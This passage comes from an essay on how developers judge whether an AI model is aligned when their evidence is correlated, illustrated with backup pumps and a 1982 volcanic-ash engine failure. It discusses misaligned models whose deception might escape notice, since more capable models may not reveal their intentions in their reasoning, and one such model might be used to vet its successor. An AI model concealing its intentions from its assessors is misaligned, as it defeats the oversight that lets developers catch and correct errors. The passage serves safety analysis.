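The condensed version might still be useful, because a reader is more likely to notice an assumption in three papers than in 200. But it might omit the assumption if the predicting agent already takes it for granted. Developers could reduce this risk by using a predictor that would need the assumption spelled out, such as one from a different model family or one trained without research on the topic.

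### Acting on dependent evidence

Engineers and scientists have always had to act on evidence that is partly dependent. Suppose each of two backup pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in a million. But a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both. If engineers' records show that a tenth of pump failures have causes that disable both pumps, they can estimate the chance of losing both at about one in 10,000.

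Carlsmith similarly thinks that humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, and that much alignment research is enough like normal science to justify some of the same optimism. In another reply to the Bowkis paper, an engineer who works on testing AI systems that operate in the physical world argued that developers can measure how well their tests cover the situations that matter, which would leave less to judgement. The engineer accepted that this doesn't solve the problem of combining dependent evidence.

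Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has progressed largely because later experiments or real-world failures exposed its mistakes. The engineers' figure for the pumps comes from pumps that failed. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped after it flew into volcanic ash near Java. The crew restarted enough of them to land safely. Aviation authorities later set up a system to warn pilots about ash, and they could do so without anyone having worked out in advance every way four engines could fail together.

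According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and the harm could be permanent. The developer may also have used that model to help assess the safety of its successor.

Optimists reply that developers can fail many times and still recover, and recent events give them some support. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk after the 2026 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Developers can keep making such corrections as long as failures are visible and limited. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. More capable models may do neither. An approver who relies on past recoveries therefore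 assumes that the next model's failures will be as visible and limited as earlier ones. That assumption could be false no matter how many failures developers have corrected.
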